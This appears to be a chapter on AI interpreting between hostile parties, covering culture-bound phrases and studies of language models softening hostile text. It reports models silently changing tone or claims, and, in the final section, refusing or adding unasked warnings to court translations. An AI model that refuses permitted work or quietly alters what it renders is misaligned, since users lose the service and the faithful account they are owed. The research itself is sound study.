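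Several US states make an exception to interpreters' duty of confidentiality for threats of imminent harm. Under Canon 5 of Iowa's code for court interpreters, an interpreter "may" disclose as much as is necessary to prevent imminent death or bodily harm. Indiana's commentary is stronger, stating that an interpreter who learns of a threat of imminent harm "should immediately disclose" it to an appropriate authority within the judicial system and seek advice about the conflict of duties. Pennsylvania has a similar rule. The American Translators Association's *The Confidentiality Dilemma in the Language Profession* defends that rule by comparing interpreters with doctors and counselors, who must report some kinds of suspected harm in most states.

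These exceptions are narrow. In *Let's Test Your Ethics*, NAJIT, a US association of court interpreters, presents the harder case of a defendant who confesses to an unrelated serious crime in a confidential conversation with his lawyer. The exception for imminent harm doesn't cover a past crime. If interpreters reported such confessions, defendants who need an interpreter could not speak as freely to their lawyers as those who don't.

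If an AI interpreter reported threats automatically, most of its reports would probably be false. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations contain a credible threat, and the system detects 9 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in one of every thousand harmless conversations, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of 109 reports, or about 8%, would be correct. If the system sent all of them to the police, arrests like the Facebook one could become routine.

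A safer system would send the alert, with the original recording, to a person who knows the language and can decide whether to involve the police. Users should know about this before they speak. The system should still deliver the rendering at once, because the listener may be the person in danger.

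## Proverbs, idioms and other culture-bound phrases

The elder's speech at the well ends with the proverb "A guest who breaks the bowl does not eat twice." The leader can't tell whether this is an insult, a threat or only a scolding unless he knows how the elder's people use it. Proverbs are culture-bound, meaning they depend on knowledge the speaker's community shares and the listener may lack. So do idioms, oaths, forms of address and even some place names.

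A literal translation of a culture-bound phrase can be unfaithful. An idiom, for example, is a fixed phrase whose meaning people can't work out from its separate words. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gives the example of a man who "got cold feet right before the wedding." The Spanish "tuvo pies fríos" translates the words literally, so a listener would think his feet were cold. "Se echó atrás" ("he backed out") conveys the intended meaning.

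Some images are easier to understand in literal translation than others. A French creditor who hears that he will get his money when pigs fly will probably understand that he won't get it, even though the equivalent French idiom is "when hens have teeth". The broken bowl is harder, because a guest who breaks a bowl is neither absurd nor obviously wicked.

### Three ways to render the proverb

An interpreter can translate the proverb literally, replace it with a proverb from the leader's culture, or translate it literally and add a short explanation. The times below assume that the interpreter speaks 150 words a minute.

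| Option | What the leader hears | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "A guest who breaks the bowl doesn't eat twice." | About 4 seconds |
| Equivalent | "Don't bite the hand that feeds you." | About 3 seconds |
| Literal with explanation | "A guest who breaks the bowl doesn't eat twice. Interpreter's note: this is a saying about guests who abuse hospitality." | 8 seconds |

The literal version adds nothing of the interpreter's own. If the leader is puzzled, he can ask what it means, and the elder can explain it himself. But after hearing an insult in front of his followers, he may not want to admit his confusion. He may also guess wrong and take "doesn't eat twice" as a threat to starve his village.

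An equivalent proverb is the quickest option to say, though a human interpreter may need longer than three seconds to think of one. It is also the least neutral, because every proverb has its own meaning. "Don't bite the hand that feeds you" is advice about the future, while in the elder's proverb the guest has already broken the bowl. The English proverb also compares the leader to a dog. "Guests, like fish, begin to smell after three days" is a joke, and its only accusation is that he has stayed too long. A functionally equivalent proverb would have to convey, with dignity, that he has abused hospitality and is no longer welcome, and English may not have one. The leader also can't tell that the interpreter has replaced the elder's proverb.

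The explanation takes about twice as long as the proverb. In consecutive interpreting the extra four seconds hardly matter, but a simultaneous interpreter may miss the elder's next sentence. The explanation also has to be as vague as the proverb. "A saying about guests who abuse hospitality" leaves the penalty open, whereas "it means he'll punish you" turns the proverb into a threat. If there is time, the interpreter can ask the elder to explain the proverb himself.

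Translating a proverb literally and adding an explanation is usually the best choice in consecutive interpreting between hostile parties. A device with a screen can save time by speaking the translation and displaying the explanation.

### "We will bury you"

On November 18, 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev spoke to Western diplomats at a reception in the Polish embassy in Moscow. He told them that history was on the Soviet side whether they liked it or not, and added "My vas pokhoronim". His interpreter translated this as "We will bury you", and newspapers around the world printed it.

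The interpreter's English was an accurate literal translation, although in the popular version of the story the interpreter mistakenly turned a harmless idiom into a threat of nuclear war. The Russian verb means to bury the dead, and speakers of both languages can also use "bury" to mean "outlive," as in "Grandmother will bury us all." A communist audience would also have thought of the *Communist Manifesto*, in which Marx and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie produces its own gravediggers. Most Western newspaper readers would not have made that connection, and a nuclear power's promise to bury them sounded like a threat to kill them.

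Khrushchev later supported the milder reading. In Washington in September 1959, he said he had meant that communism would replace capitalism in the course of history. In Yugoslavia in 1963, he joked that nobody would do the burying with a shovel, and said the West's own working class would do it. By then he had reasons to sound peaceful, so these explanations are weak evidence by themselves. His remark about history immediately before the famous sentence is better evidence.

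"We will live to see you buried" would have kept the funeral image and made it clearer than "We will bury you" did that Khrushchev was not promising to do the killing. It would have made a duller headline and deprived American politicians of a slogan they quoted for years, but it would probably have changed little else. Western governments had stronger reasons for alarm than his wording, because two weeks earlier Soviet tanks had crushed the Hungarian uprising and the Soviet government had hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France over their invasion of Egypt.

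Khrushchev was telling his guests to their faces that their political systems would die, and he chose a rude way to say it. "We will outlive you", which people sometimes propose as the correct translation, would have been too mild.

### Japan's "mokusatsu" reply

On July 26, 1945, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused. Two days later Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "kill". Its meanings range from taking no notice of something to treating it with silent contempt, and some Japanese speakers have argued that it can also mean withholding comment. The Japanese news agency Dōmei translated it as "ignore", and Allied newspapers reported that Japan had rejected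 the terms.

According to the legend, Suzuki meant "no comment", a translator picked the wrong sense, and the United States therefore bombed Hiroshima on August 6. The first claim has serious defenders, including Kazuo Kawai, who edited an English-language newspaper in Tokyo during the war and argued in 1950 that Suzuki had wanted to avoid taking a position. The cabinet was divided, and the foreign minister hoped to delay an answer until the Soviet Union had responded to a request to mediate.

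The rest of Suzuki's statement makes "no comment" difficult to accept, and would not have been neutral however *mokusatsu* was translated. According to the Japanese press, he also called the declaration a rehash of earlier Allied terms, saw no great value in it, and promised to press on with the war.

The dates also count against the legend. On July 25, the day before the declaration, the American military was ordered to use the first atomic bomb as soon after about August 3 as the weather allowed. The order doesn't settle the matter, because President Truman could still have canceled it, but he wrote in his diary the same day that he was sure the Japanese would not accept the terms. American codebreakers were also reading telegrams in which Japan's foreign minister ruled out unconditional surrender. A reply of "no comment" would not have been the prompt acceptance the Allies had asked for.

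A different translation would therefore probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. At most, it might have given American officials who wanted to soften the terms an argument for asking Tokyo to clarify. Suzuki had spoken aloud, but translators abroad were working from news reports, so they had time to keep the Japanese word, list its possible meanings, and quote the sentences around it. If Suzuki was being vague on purpose to hold his cabinet together, only this approach would have preserved his vagueness.

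### Names that take sides

A place name can imply a claim to the place. Japan administers a group of small islands in the East China Sea that it calls the Senkakus, while China claims them and calls them the Diaoyu Islands. On February 10, 2025, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK showed an English-language news report about talks between Japan and the United States, with automatic Chinese subtitles. An employee noticed that some subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to a newspaper report in AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

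NHK shut down the subtitle service in all nine languages the same day. The service used Google's AI and had been running since 2020. Two days later NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the service's translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own translation system.

The system had replaced the islands' name the way a translator replaces one proverb with another. "Diaoyu" is the usual name in Chinese, so it sounds natural. But the English report had used "Senkaku", and the Chinese name implied a position that NHK doesn't hold. The first subtitle also combines the islands' Chinese name with a Japanese prefecture, which neither government would do.

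NHK had a recent reason to be strict. In August 2024, a Chinese employee of an NHK group company said in a Chinese-language radio bulletin that the islands were Chinese territory. The Japan Times (2024) reported that NHK considered this a breach of its standards for international broadcasting, which represent the Japanese government's official views, and that the telecommunications ministry had formally rebuked the broadcaster.

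Interpreters between opponents also have to choose whether to keep the speaker's name for a disputed place. If a Japanese delegate says "Senkaku" to a Chinese delegate and the interpreter says "Diaoyu", the exchange becomes less provocative because the Japanese delegate appears to concede the name. This is the same kind of error as making Ahmadinejad say "Israel". The interpreter should use the speaker's name and, if the listener may not recognize it, add the other name as the interpreter's own note.

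### Courtesy in Japanese emails

Cultures also differ in how much courtesy a message needs. In the study where GPT-4.5 added "my failure to check properly" to an American's email, Tenzer and colleagues compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a translation. The second described the sender as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, culturally sensitive tone. The third added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette. The emails asked for more time, declined an after-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologized for sending wrong data, and thanked a supervisor for approving a proposal.

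Two trained readers counted the features that made each version more or less polite. None of the English emails opened with a Japanese-style apology, such as one for the trouble the message was about to cause. GPT-4.5 added two of these apologies under the plain prompt, which gave no instructions about culture, three under the second prompt and two under the third. Cultural instructions had a larger effect on words that strengthen an apology or thanks. The English emails had six of these intensifiers and the plain translations seven, but each tailored set had 12. Only the plain translations kept the assertive American habit of thanking a supervisor in advance for agreeing. The requests and refusals themselves did not become clearly more or less direct.

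Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated all 15 translations on a seven-point scale. The average rating for appropriateness of tone was 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the second and 5.83 for the third. Average willingness to go along with the email rose from 5.41 with the plain prompt to 5.64 with the third. These gains are small, from a fairly high starting point, and probably occurred because readers found the translations more natural.

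But the raters never saw the English emails, so they could judge whether a message suited a Japanese office but not whether it said what the sender meant. If a developer used ratings like these for preference training, the model would learn to add humility regardless of the original's tone.

Tenzer and colleagues tested only polite emails, so we can only infer how GPT-4.5 would have handled a deliberately blunt one. Suppose an employee writes to a supervisor, "You ignored two warnings about this timeline. I won't take the blame when it fails." In their third prompt, the researchers told the model that Japanese writers avoid confrontation, and asked it to add language that preserves the face of both sender and reader. A model that followed those instructions would have to weaken the accusation or surround it with apologies. The supervisor might then think the employee was merely worried about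 the timeline, not furious.

A literal translation has the opposite problem, because ordinary American directness can already sound rude in Japanese. One way to aim between the two is to keep the distance between the message and what is normal:

bluntness of the rendering = listener's norm + (bluntness of the original − speaker's norm)

On a bluntness scale from 0 to 10, Americans might normally write to a supervisor at 4 and Japanese employees at 1 (the numbers are invented). If an American's angry email is at 7, a Japanese translation that keeps its force should be at about 1 + (7 − 4) = 4, as far above the Japanese norm as the original was above the American one. A translation at 7 would sharpen the email, and one at 1 would soften it. In practice, the translator might keep ordinary polite verb endings but leave out the apologies and humble phrases. Nobody can measure bluntness this precisely,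 and offices differ within a country, but the formula distinguishes adaptation from softening, because only softening reduces the email's distance from the norm.

### How well language models handle culture-bound phrases

In an early study, *Can ChatGPT capture swearing nuances*, Shormani (2024) had ChatGPT translate 30 Arabic oaths, many of them from Yemen, into English, and it got some of them badly wrong. An oath can matter a great deal in a quarrel because it shows the listener how committed the speaker is to a threat. In one of the 30, literally "divorce upon me", the speaker stakes his marriage on his word. ChatGPT took the Arabic for "upon me" as a woman's name and wrote "Aliya divorces me". It also turned an oath on the Qur'an into "Above the rosary!" and "God blind me!" into "My eyes fail me!"

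Shormani compared ChatGPT's versions with translations that he and two colleagues had published earlier, and only six of the 30 match almost word for word. This comparison overstates ChatGPT's failures, since some of the human versions are questionable too. One of them, "By the Sacredness of Marriage!", is dignified, but a listener can't tell from it that the man has put his own marriage at risk. Shormani also criticizes ChatGPT for "May a calamity befall me!", which an English speaker would understand as an oath. He doesn't say which version of ChatGPT he used, and the results are now only of historical interest.

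Newer models do much better but still tend to stay close to the literal wording. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of models on sentences from novels, across 12 language combinations. One of their examples is a sarcastic Chinese remark that literally means "Do I have to give you an award?" They prefer "What do you want, a medal?", because an English listener might take the literal version for a sincere question.

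Yuan and colleagues had models translate without special instructions, with a prompt to preserve the meaning, and with a prompt to write naturally for the new readers. The translations made without special instructions were closer to those made with the meaning-preserving prompt. Asking for natural text raised the naturalness of GPT-4o's translations from 4.61 to 4.94 on a seven-point scale but lowered their fidelity from 5.10 to 4.94. Fidelity fell in 10 of 12 such comparisons, mostly by small amounts. They define fidelity as keeping the literal meaning and content, so these scores don't measure changes in tone. An AI system did the scoring, and it agreed with human judges only moderately, about as well as the human judges agreed with each other.

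Phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts were the hardest kind of cultural item in this test. Place names and natural features were the easiest, though the NHK subtitles show that a translation can still use the wrong name. Some models picked the right rendering of a phrase in a multiple-choice question but then translated it badly in a sentence, so not all their mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. Letting a model reason before it translated improved fidelity more than naturalness, but reasoning takes time that a live conversation may not allow.

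*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests for proverbs. It contains 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, including 5,650 from Palestine and 747 in Kashmiri, with meanings written by native speakers. Seven models had to explain proverbs in English, sort them into 20 categories, and find a proverb in another language with the same lesson. Commercial models did better than open ones, but all struggled with dialects, less common languages and sayings specific to one culture. Finding an equivalent was among the hardest tasks. One measure counts an answer as right only if it is exactly the proverb the annotators chose, so a model can fail it with an equally good one.

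The elder's proverb at the well is probably in a local dialect, so these results are another reason to prefer the literal version with an explanation. The test also matches proverbs by their lesson, so a model could score well on it and still replace a contemptuous saying with a gentle one with the same lesson.

A model that can't find an equivalent may make one up. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark for Persian, tests whether models can give the Persian equivalent of an English idiom or proverb. It puts invented expressions and word-for-word translations in the same separate category, which makes sense when the task is to find an equivalent. But the two are very different for an interpreter, because a literal translation at least contains what the speaker said, while an invented proverb makes him seem to quote a traditional saying that doesn't exist.

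Developers can also make translations of idioms worse by relying on automatic scores. Quality estimation programs rate a translation by comparing it with the original, without a correct translation as a reference, and companies use them to filter or choose translations. Marmonier and colleagues tested 11 of these programs, and ten language models acting as judges, on English sentences that each had a literal and an idiomatic translation. For programs where a higher score is better, they divided the average score of the literal translations by that of the idiomatic ones. For example, averages of 84 for the literal translations and 80 for the idiomatic ones give a ratio of 1.05. A ratio above 1 means that the program gives the wrong translations higher scores on average.

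Most of the systems preferred the literal translations. Only two of the 11 programs and one of the ten language models consistently preferred the idiomatic ones. A company that generates several translations and keeps the one with the highest score could therefore reject "he backed out" and give the bride's family a word-for-word translation of "he got cold feet."

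## How language models soften hostile text when they rewrite it

Most of the evidence that language models soften hostile words comes from rewriting within one language, as when somebody asks a model to polish a message before sending it. Whether models also soften hostile words when they translate is a separate question. Rewriting is easier to measure because one reader can judge both versions, and it is the best-measured form of politeness drift, a language model's tendency to make text more courteous than its source without being asked.

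### How much hostility survives polishing

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how well a reader can judge a writer's hostility after a model has polished the message. Their tests, called MEZZO, use 33,841 English tweets, comments, requests and short essays. People had already rated these for toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, irony, empathy or distress, or labeled them by topic or as positive or negative.

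Four small, freely downloadable models polished the messages: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba. Each received a request that an ordinary user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, Chen and Chen also had translation programs turn every message into German and back into English. This back-translation rewords a text without trying to improve it, so it shows how much hostility a message loses through rewording alone.

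The main readers were classifiers that Chen and Chen had trained on original messages to predict people's ratings. Retention measures how much of a signal, such as hostility, a reader can still recover from the polished text:

retention = r(polished) ÷ r(original)

Here r is the correlation between the reader's scores and people's ratings of the original messages. It is 1 if the reader ranks the messages exactly as people did, and 0 if the two rankings have nothing to do with each other. For toxicity, r was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, so retention was 0.345 ÷ 0.830, or 42%. (Sentiment, meaning positive or negative, has no such ranking, so its retention uses a different accuracy score.)

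| Who reworded the messages | Text changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Emotion intensity kept | Sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 76% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Back-translation | 21% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Polishing with a language model removed hostility and rudeness far more than anything else. A tenant's contemptuous complaint, for example, would still read as a complaint but lose the contempt. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the classifier could still tell positive from negative as well as before, but could no longer judge well how toxic the originals had been.

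The loss of toxicity signal depends on which words change as well as how much text changes. Qwen2.5-7B changed only slightly more text than back-translation did, yet it lost three times as much of the signal. Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84%, and intensifiers from 65%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Angry people show their anger with swearing and rows of exclamation marks, which style guides treat as clutter.

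Some hostile messages are easy to tell from careless ones, such as a message that calls a stranger a moron. Chen and Chen therefore go too far when they conclude that a model polishing messages can't distinguish the two because they look the same on the surface. When Qwen3-14B polished messages that contained profanity, it removed the profanity from only 26% of them.

Llama-3.1-8B also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, almost all of them very hostile. Chen and Chen left these refusals out of the 42% retention figure. Counting each refusal as the message the reader receives lowers retention to 31%. The Qwen models hardly ever refused.

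### Why the worst messages lose the most

Chen and Chen found that polishing softens strongly hostile messages more than mildly hostile ones. They plotted the classifier's score for the polished messages against its score for the originals, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. For Llama-3.1-8B and toxicity, the slope was 0.59 below the bend and 0.06 above it, so above the bend, more toxic originals led to only slightly higher scores after polishing.

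Each slope shows how much of the difference between two messages remains after polishing. Messages that start one point apart end up, on average, 0.59 points apart if they are mild but only 0.06 apart if they are hostile, so an insult and a tirade come out sounding almost equally hostile. Politeness followed a weaker version of the same pattern, with a slope of 0.88 for polite messages and 0.42 for rude ones.

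People rated one dismissive comment 0.17 for toxicity and an openly hostile one 0.89. The classifier gave the originals 0.33 and 0.93 but the polished versions 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile comment scored as the milder of the two after polishing. Polishing changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removes both the insult and the person who will start the trouble.

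A reader who knows that a model softens everything might try to correct for it. If polishing lowered every message by the same amount, the reader could simply add that amount back. But if it turns differently hostile messages into nearly the same text, there is much less left to correct. To find out which happens, Chen and Chen retrained the classifier on polished messages, paired with people's ratings of the originals. Its correlation for toxicity rose from 0.345 to 0.533, against 0.830 on original text:

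(0.533 − 0.345) ÷ (0.830 − 0.345) = 0.39

The retrained reader therefore recovered 39% of what was lost in polishing, and 54% for politeness. A larger classifier trained on more than the 4,000 or so messages used here might recover more. A language model did worse as the reader. When Chen and Chen told it that an AI had polished the message and asked it to judge the original writer, it closed only 6% of the gap, so the warning did little to help it tell how hostile the original was.

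Chen and Chen also simulated a moderator looking for the most toxic tenth of writers when half of all writers polish their text with Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier found 73% of the toxic writers who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used the model.

No person read the polished messages in this study, and people might notice coldness that a classifier misses. The models were small, the text was all English, and each message was presented without the rest of the quarrel. MEZZO also doesn't measure threats. A model could turn "Take your men off the well by Friday or we will" into a request, and a toxicity score might barely change because the original contains no swear word or exclamation mark.

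### What human readers noticed

In an earlier experiment, *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected web sentences containing 599 slurs, obscenities and other sensitive or informal expressions. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times, asking only for a paraphrase and not mentioning style. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels (formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo) without knowing which were which.

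Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences and 37.9% of the derogatory ones stayed at the same level after paraphrasing. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 levels on average and derogatory ones by 0.87. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a sentence at the top level can only move down and disagreements between annotators pull extreme ratings toward the middle. But the polite sentences, which could only move up, rose by just 0.16, so most of the drop must come from the model.

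GPT-4o-mini openly refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Usually it softened the sentence without saying so. In one example, "Hey" followed by an anti-gay slur became "Hello, individual". The recipient might find that greeting odd but would not know that the writer had attacked him, or for what.

Open language models did not reliably detect the change. When Ferrara and colleagues had six of them classify the same sentences, several put most paraphrases at the same level as the originals. Taboo sentences fell by only 0.6 levels according to the labels from one model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

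### Telling a model to keep the tone

Chen and Chen also varied the request. In one version, they asked the model to preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity, including how angry or polite the message sounded.

| Request | Llama-3.1-8B: text changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity kept | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar only | 6% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
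| Polish but keep the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Polish | 36% | 42% | 10% | 94% |
| Make it sound more professional | 63% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

Qwen3-14B kept the tone by changing almost nothing, so its perfect score is less relevant to interpreting, which requires changing every word. Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because it reworded as much with the instruction as it did under the plain request. The instruction raised its retention from 42% to 64% and cut its refusals in the toxicity test from 7.5% to 1.1%, but more than a third of the signal was still missing.

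Larger commercial models also follow such instructions only in part. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and first-person pronouns. All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction, toward more polished and formal prose. When the prompt asked them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change shrank by 32%. The instruction limited what the models added, such as longer words, more than what they removed, such as "I" and "my". The stories weren't hostile, so the experiment didn't measure how much contempt would survive a rewrite.

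The most recent evidence is more encouraging. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of how language models label toxic comments, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write paraphrases meant to keep each comment's meaning, tone and politeness. Among comments that people had judged toxic, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged 74.0% of the originals and 70.2% of the paraphrases as toxic. Sonnet itself flagged 78.8% of the originals and 76.4% of the paraphrases.

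This loss is small, but Yue and Vance didn't set out to test softening. A yes-or-no flag can't show that a vile comment has become merely rude, and the two judges come from the same company as the model that wrote the paraphrases. Sonnet was also told to keep the politeness level, so the result doesn't show what it would do by default.

Yue and Vance's main finding is that language models tend to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Replacing "you" with third-person words in toxic comments, and changing nothing else, lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 74.0% to 65.1%. A language model used to score rewrites may therefore register a drop in hostility when only a pronoun has changed. Conventional classifiers, the type used as the main readers in MEZZO, reacted to "you"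 much less.

### Edits that change what the writer claims

Softening can also change what a text says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, based on an expert's comments. The models often changed the argument, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

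One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, reversed the first claim by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. This looks more like a mistake than politeness, but many of the edits also shifted the text toward support for the cars.

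In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and some of them could use a model. Those who let the model do much of the writing produced a 68.9% higher proportion of neutral essays than those without access. This is weaker evidence about editing, because these users left the choice of argument partly to the model.

Counting emotional words is a poor way to check whether a model has kept somebody's anger, because a rewrite can add emotional words and still soften hostile text. When the models made general revisions to the student essays, the share of positive emotional words rose by 37% to 54%, and the share of negative ones by 24% to 38%. Van Nuenen also counted more emotional words after rewriting. Chen and Chen's comparison with a compressor can explain how both happen, because a model can add a little feeling to every text while it removes the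 difference between a calm writer and a furious one. In their data, Llama-3.1-8B made calm messages sound more distressed and hostile ones less toxic.

### Passing a text through a model many times

A small bias can grow if one model's output becomes the next one's input, as Mead warned about interpreters who translate a colleague's improved version. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* with chains of 50 steps. Each chain began with a text written by people, used one of six models, and repeated one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

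Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few steps, but when the models only rephrased the text, its positivity stayed much the same. Chen and Chen also found that hostility disappeared while sentiment stayed intact.

To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of the chain from its score at the start:

final score = a + b × initial score

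The closer b is to 0, the less the final toxicity depends on the starting toxicity. The strength of the pull is 1 − b, and the texts move toward a toxicity of a ÷ (1 − b). With invented values of a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, a text that starts at a toxicity of 0.8 ends at 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.09. A second chain of the same length would bring it down to 0.019. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length. The pull was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase, which is the closest of the three instructions to what an interpreter does. The experiment started from only 20 texts and used models that are now old.

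Comparing models after a single step can also be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, the model received a text and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. An average of 8.8 of the 26 details in a short news article remained at the end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Emotional texts became less intense, especially those expressing moral anger and similar negative feelings.

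People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and felt less. However, the instruction was to share the important parts, and an interpreter who received it would also leave things out. The chains are therefore better evidence about AI systems that relay messages than about systems that must render every sentence.

### Request, preference training or safety training

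The simplest explanation for politeness drift is that people ask for it. Someone who wants a message polished may well want the swearing removed. Researchers have tested this explanation more than any other, and it accounts for part of the effect. In MEZZO, models removed the most hostility when asked to make a message more professional, and almost none when asked to correct its grammar.

But models also change a text's style and tone when the request is neutral. Van Nuenen found that the prompt "Please rewrite the following story" changed the style slightly more than "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning" did. GPT-4o-mini softened slurs when told only to paraphrase.

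Another possible cause is preference training, which tends to reward courtesy. Perez and colleagues came closest to testing this on rewriting. They ran their chains with two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull away from toxicity but barely changed the level toward which the texts moved. The base models were already drifting toward harmless text, so preference training can't be the whole cause. One likely reason for their drift is that most writing isn't toxic, so a model that moves toward typical writing drops insults. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because fine-tuning a model to follow instructions usually involves other kinds of training.

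In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) describe in more detail how preference training can leave a model too mild. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, the model that softened most in MEZZO, to reply with a requested amount of emotion. The pleasantness scale ran from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant). For each request, the model wrote several candidate replies, a program scored their emotion, and the training rewarded those closest to the target.

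After training, raising the requested pleasantness by one point still raised the measured pleasantness of the reply by only 0.26 points, where a model that followed the request exactly would raise it by 1. For arousal, meaning how agitated or excited the reply sounds, the figure was 0.13. Kim and Khalid attribute this to a lack of strongly emotional candidate replies for the training to reward. Even the most extreme candidate for each prompt averaged only about 0.22 from neutral on pleasantness. When they trained on more extreme requests and had the model write more candidates with more random variation, the figure for pleasantness rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but arousal hardly improved.

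This is good evidence for a mechanism, but it can't show why the candidates were so mild, because Llama-3.1-8B had already been through preference training when the experiment began. The task was also to write new replies, not to rewrite someone else's words.

The scores are open to question because no person checked them. For example, the program compared two replies to a headline about outdated baby food and rated "Ugh, that's disturbing" as more negative than one that began "That's just disgusting to think about". Many readers would rate the second reply as more negative.

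Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output, is the least tested of the likely causes. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening they found to such alignment techniques, but they used only one model to paraphrase the sentences and didn't compare it with a version that lacked that training. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals look like an effect of safety training, since nearly all involved very hostile messages, but they don't show that the same training softened the messages the model agreed to rewrite.

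To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same messages and the same request to copies of one model from before and after each stage of its training. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish such copies, so researchers outside the large companies could run this test.

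## How language models handle hostile text when they translate it

Researchers have measured heavy softening when language models rewrite messages. The effect may be weaker in translation, because someone who asks for a translation, unlike someone who asks a model to polish a message, doesn't want the message changed.

A model asked to translate the elder's speech at the well can fail in four ways. It can refuse, translate everything but attach a disclaimer (such as a warning about offensive language), soften the insult without saying so, or add toxicity that wasn't in the elder's words. The leader will usually notice a refusal or a disclaimer, but he has no way to notice softening or added toxicity.

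### Refusals and disclaimers

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) introduces TF-RefusalBench, a test built from the court's public rulings to measure how often this happens.

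The researchers searched criminal rulings since 2000 for long paragraphs with at least one obscene, sexual or violent word and found 648 extracts. Three language models compared the extracts in pairs to rank them by severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. These were all in German or French, so the researchers used Grok 4.3, a model with weak safeguards, to translate them so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. They combined the texts with different instructions to produce 5,200 prompts, 2,400 for translation and the rest for summaries. Five freely downloadable models received each prompt three times, and three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

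| Model | Translations refused | Translations with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss) | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma 4 would score almost perfectly on a test that counted only refusals, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. Court staff may take such a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the case. In a live conversation, the listener may also think the warning came from the speaker.

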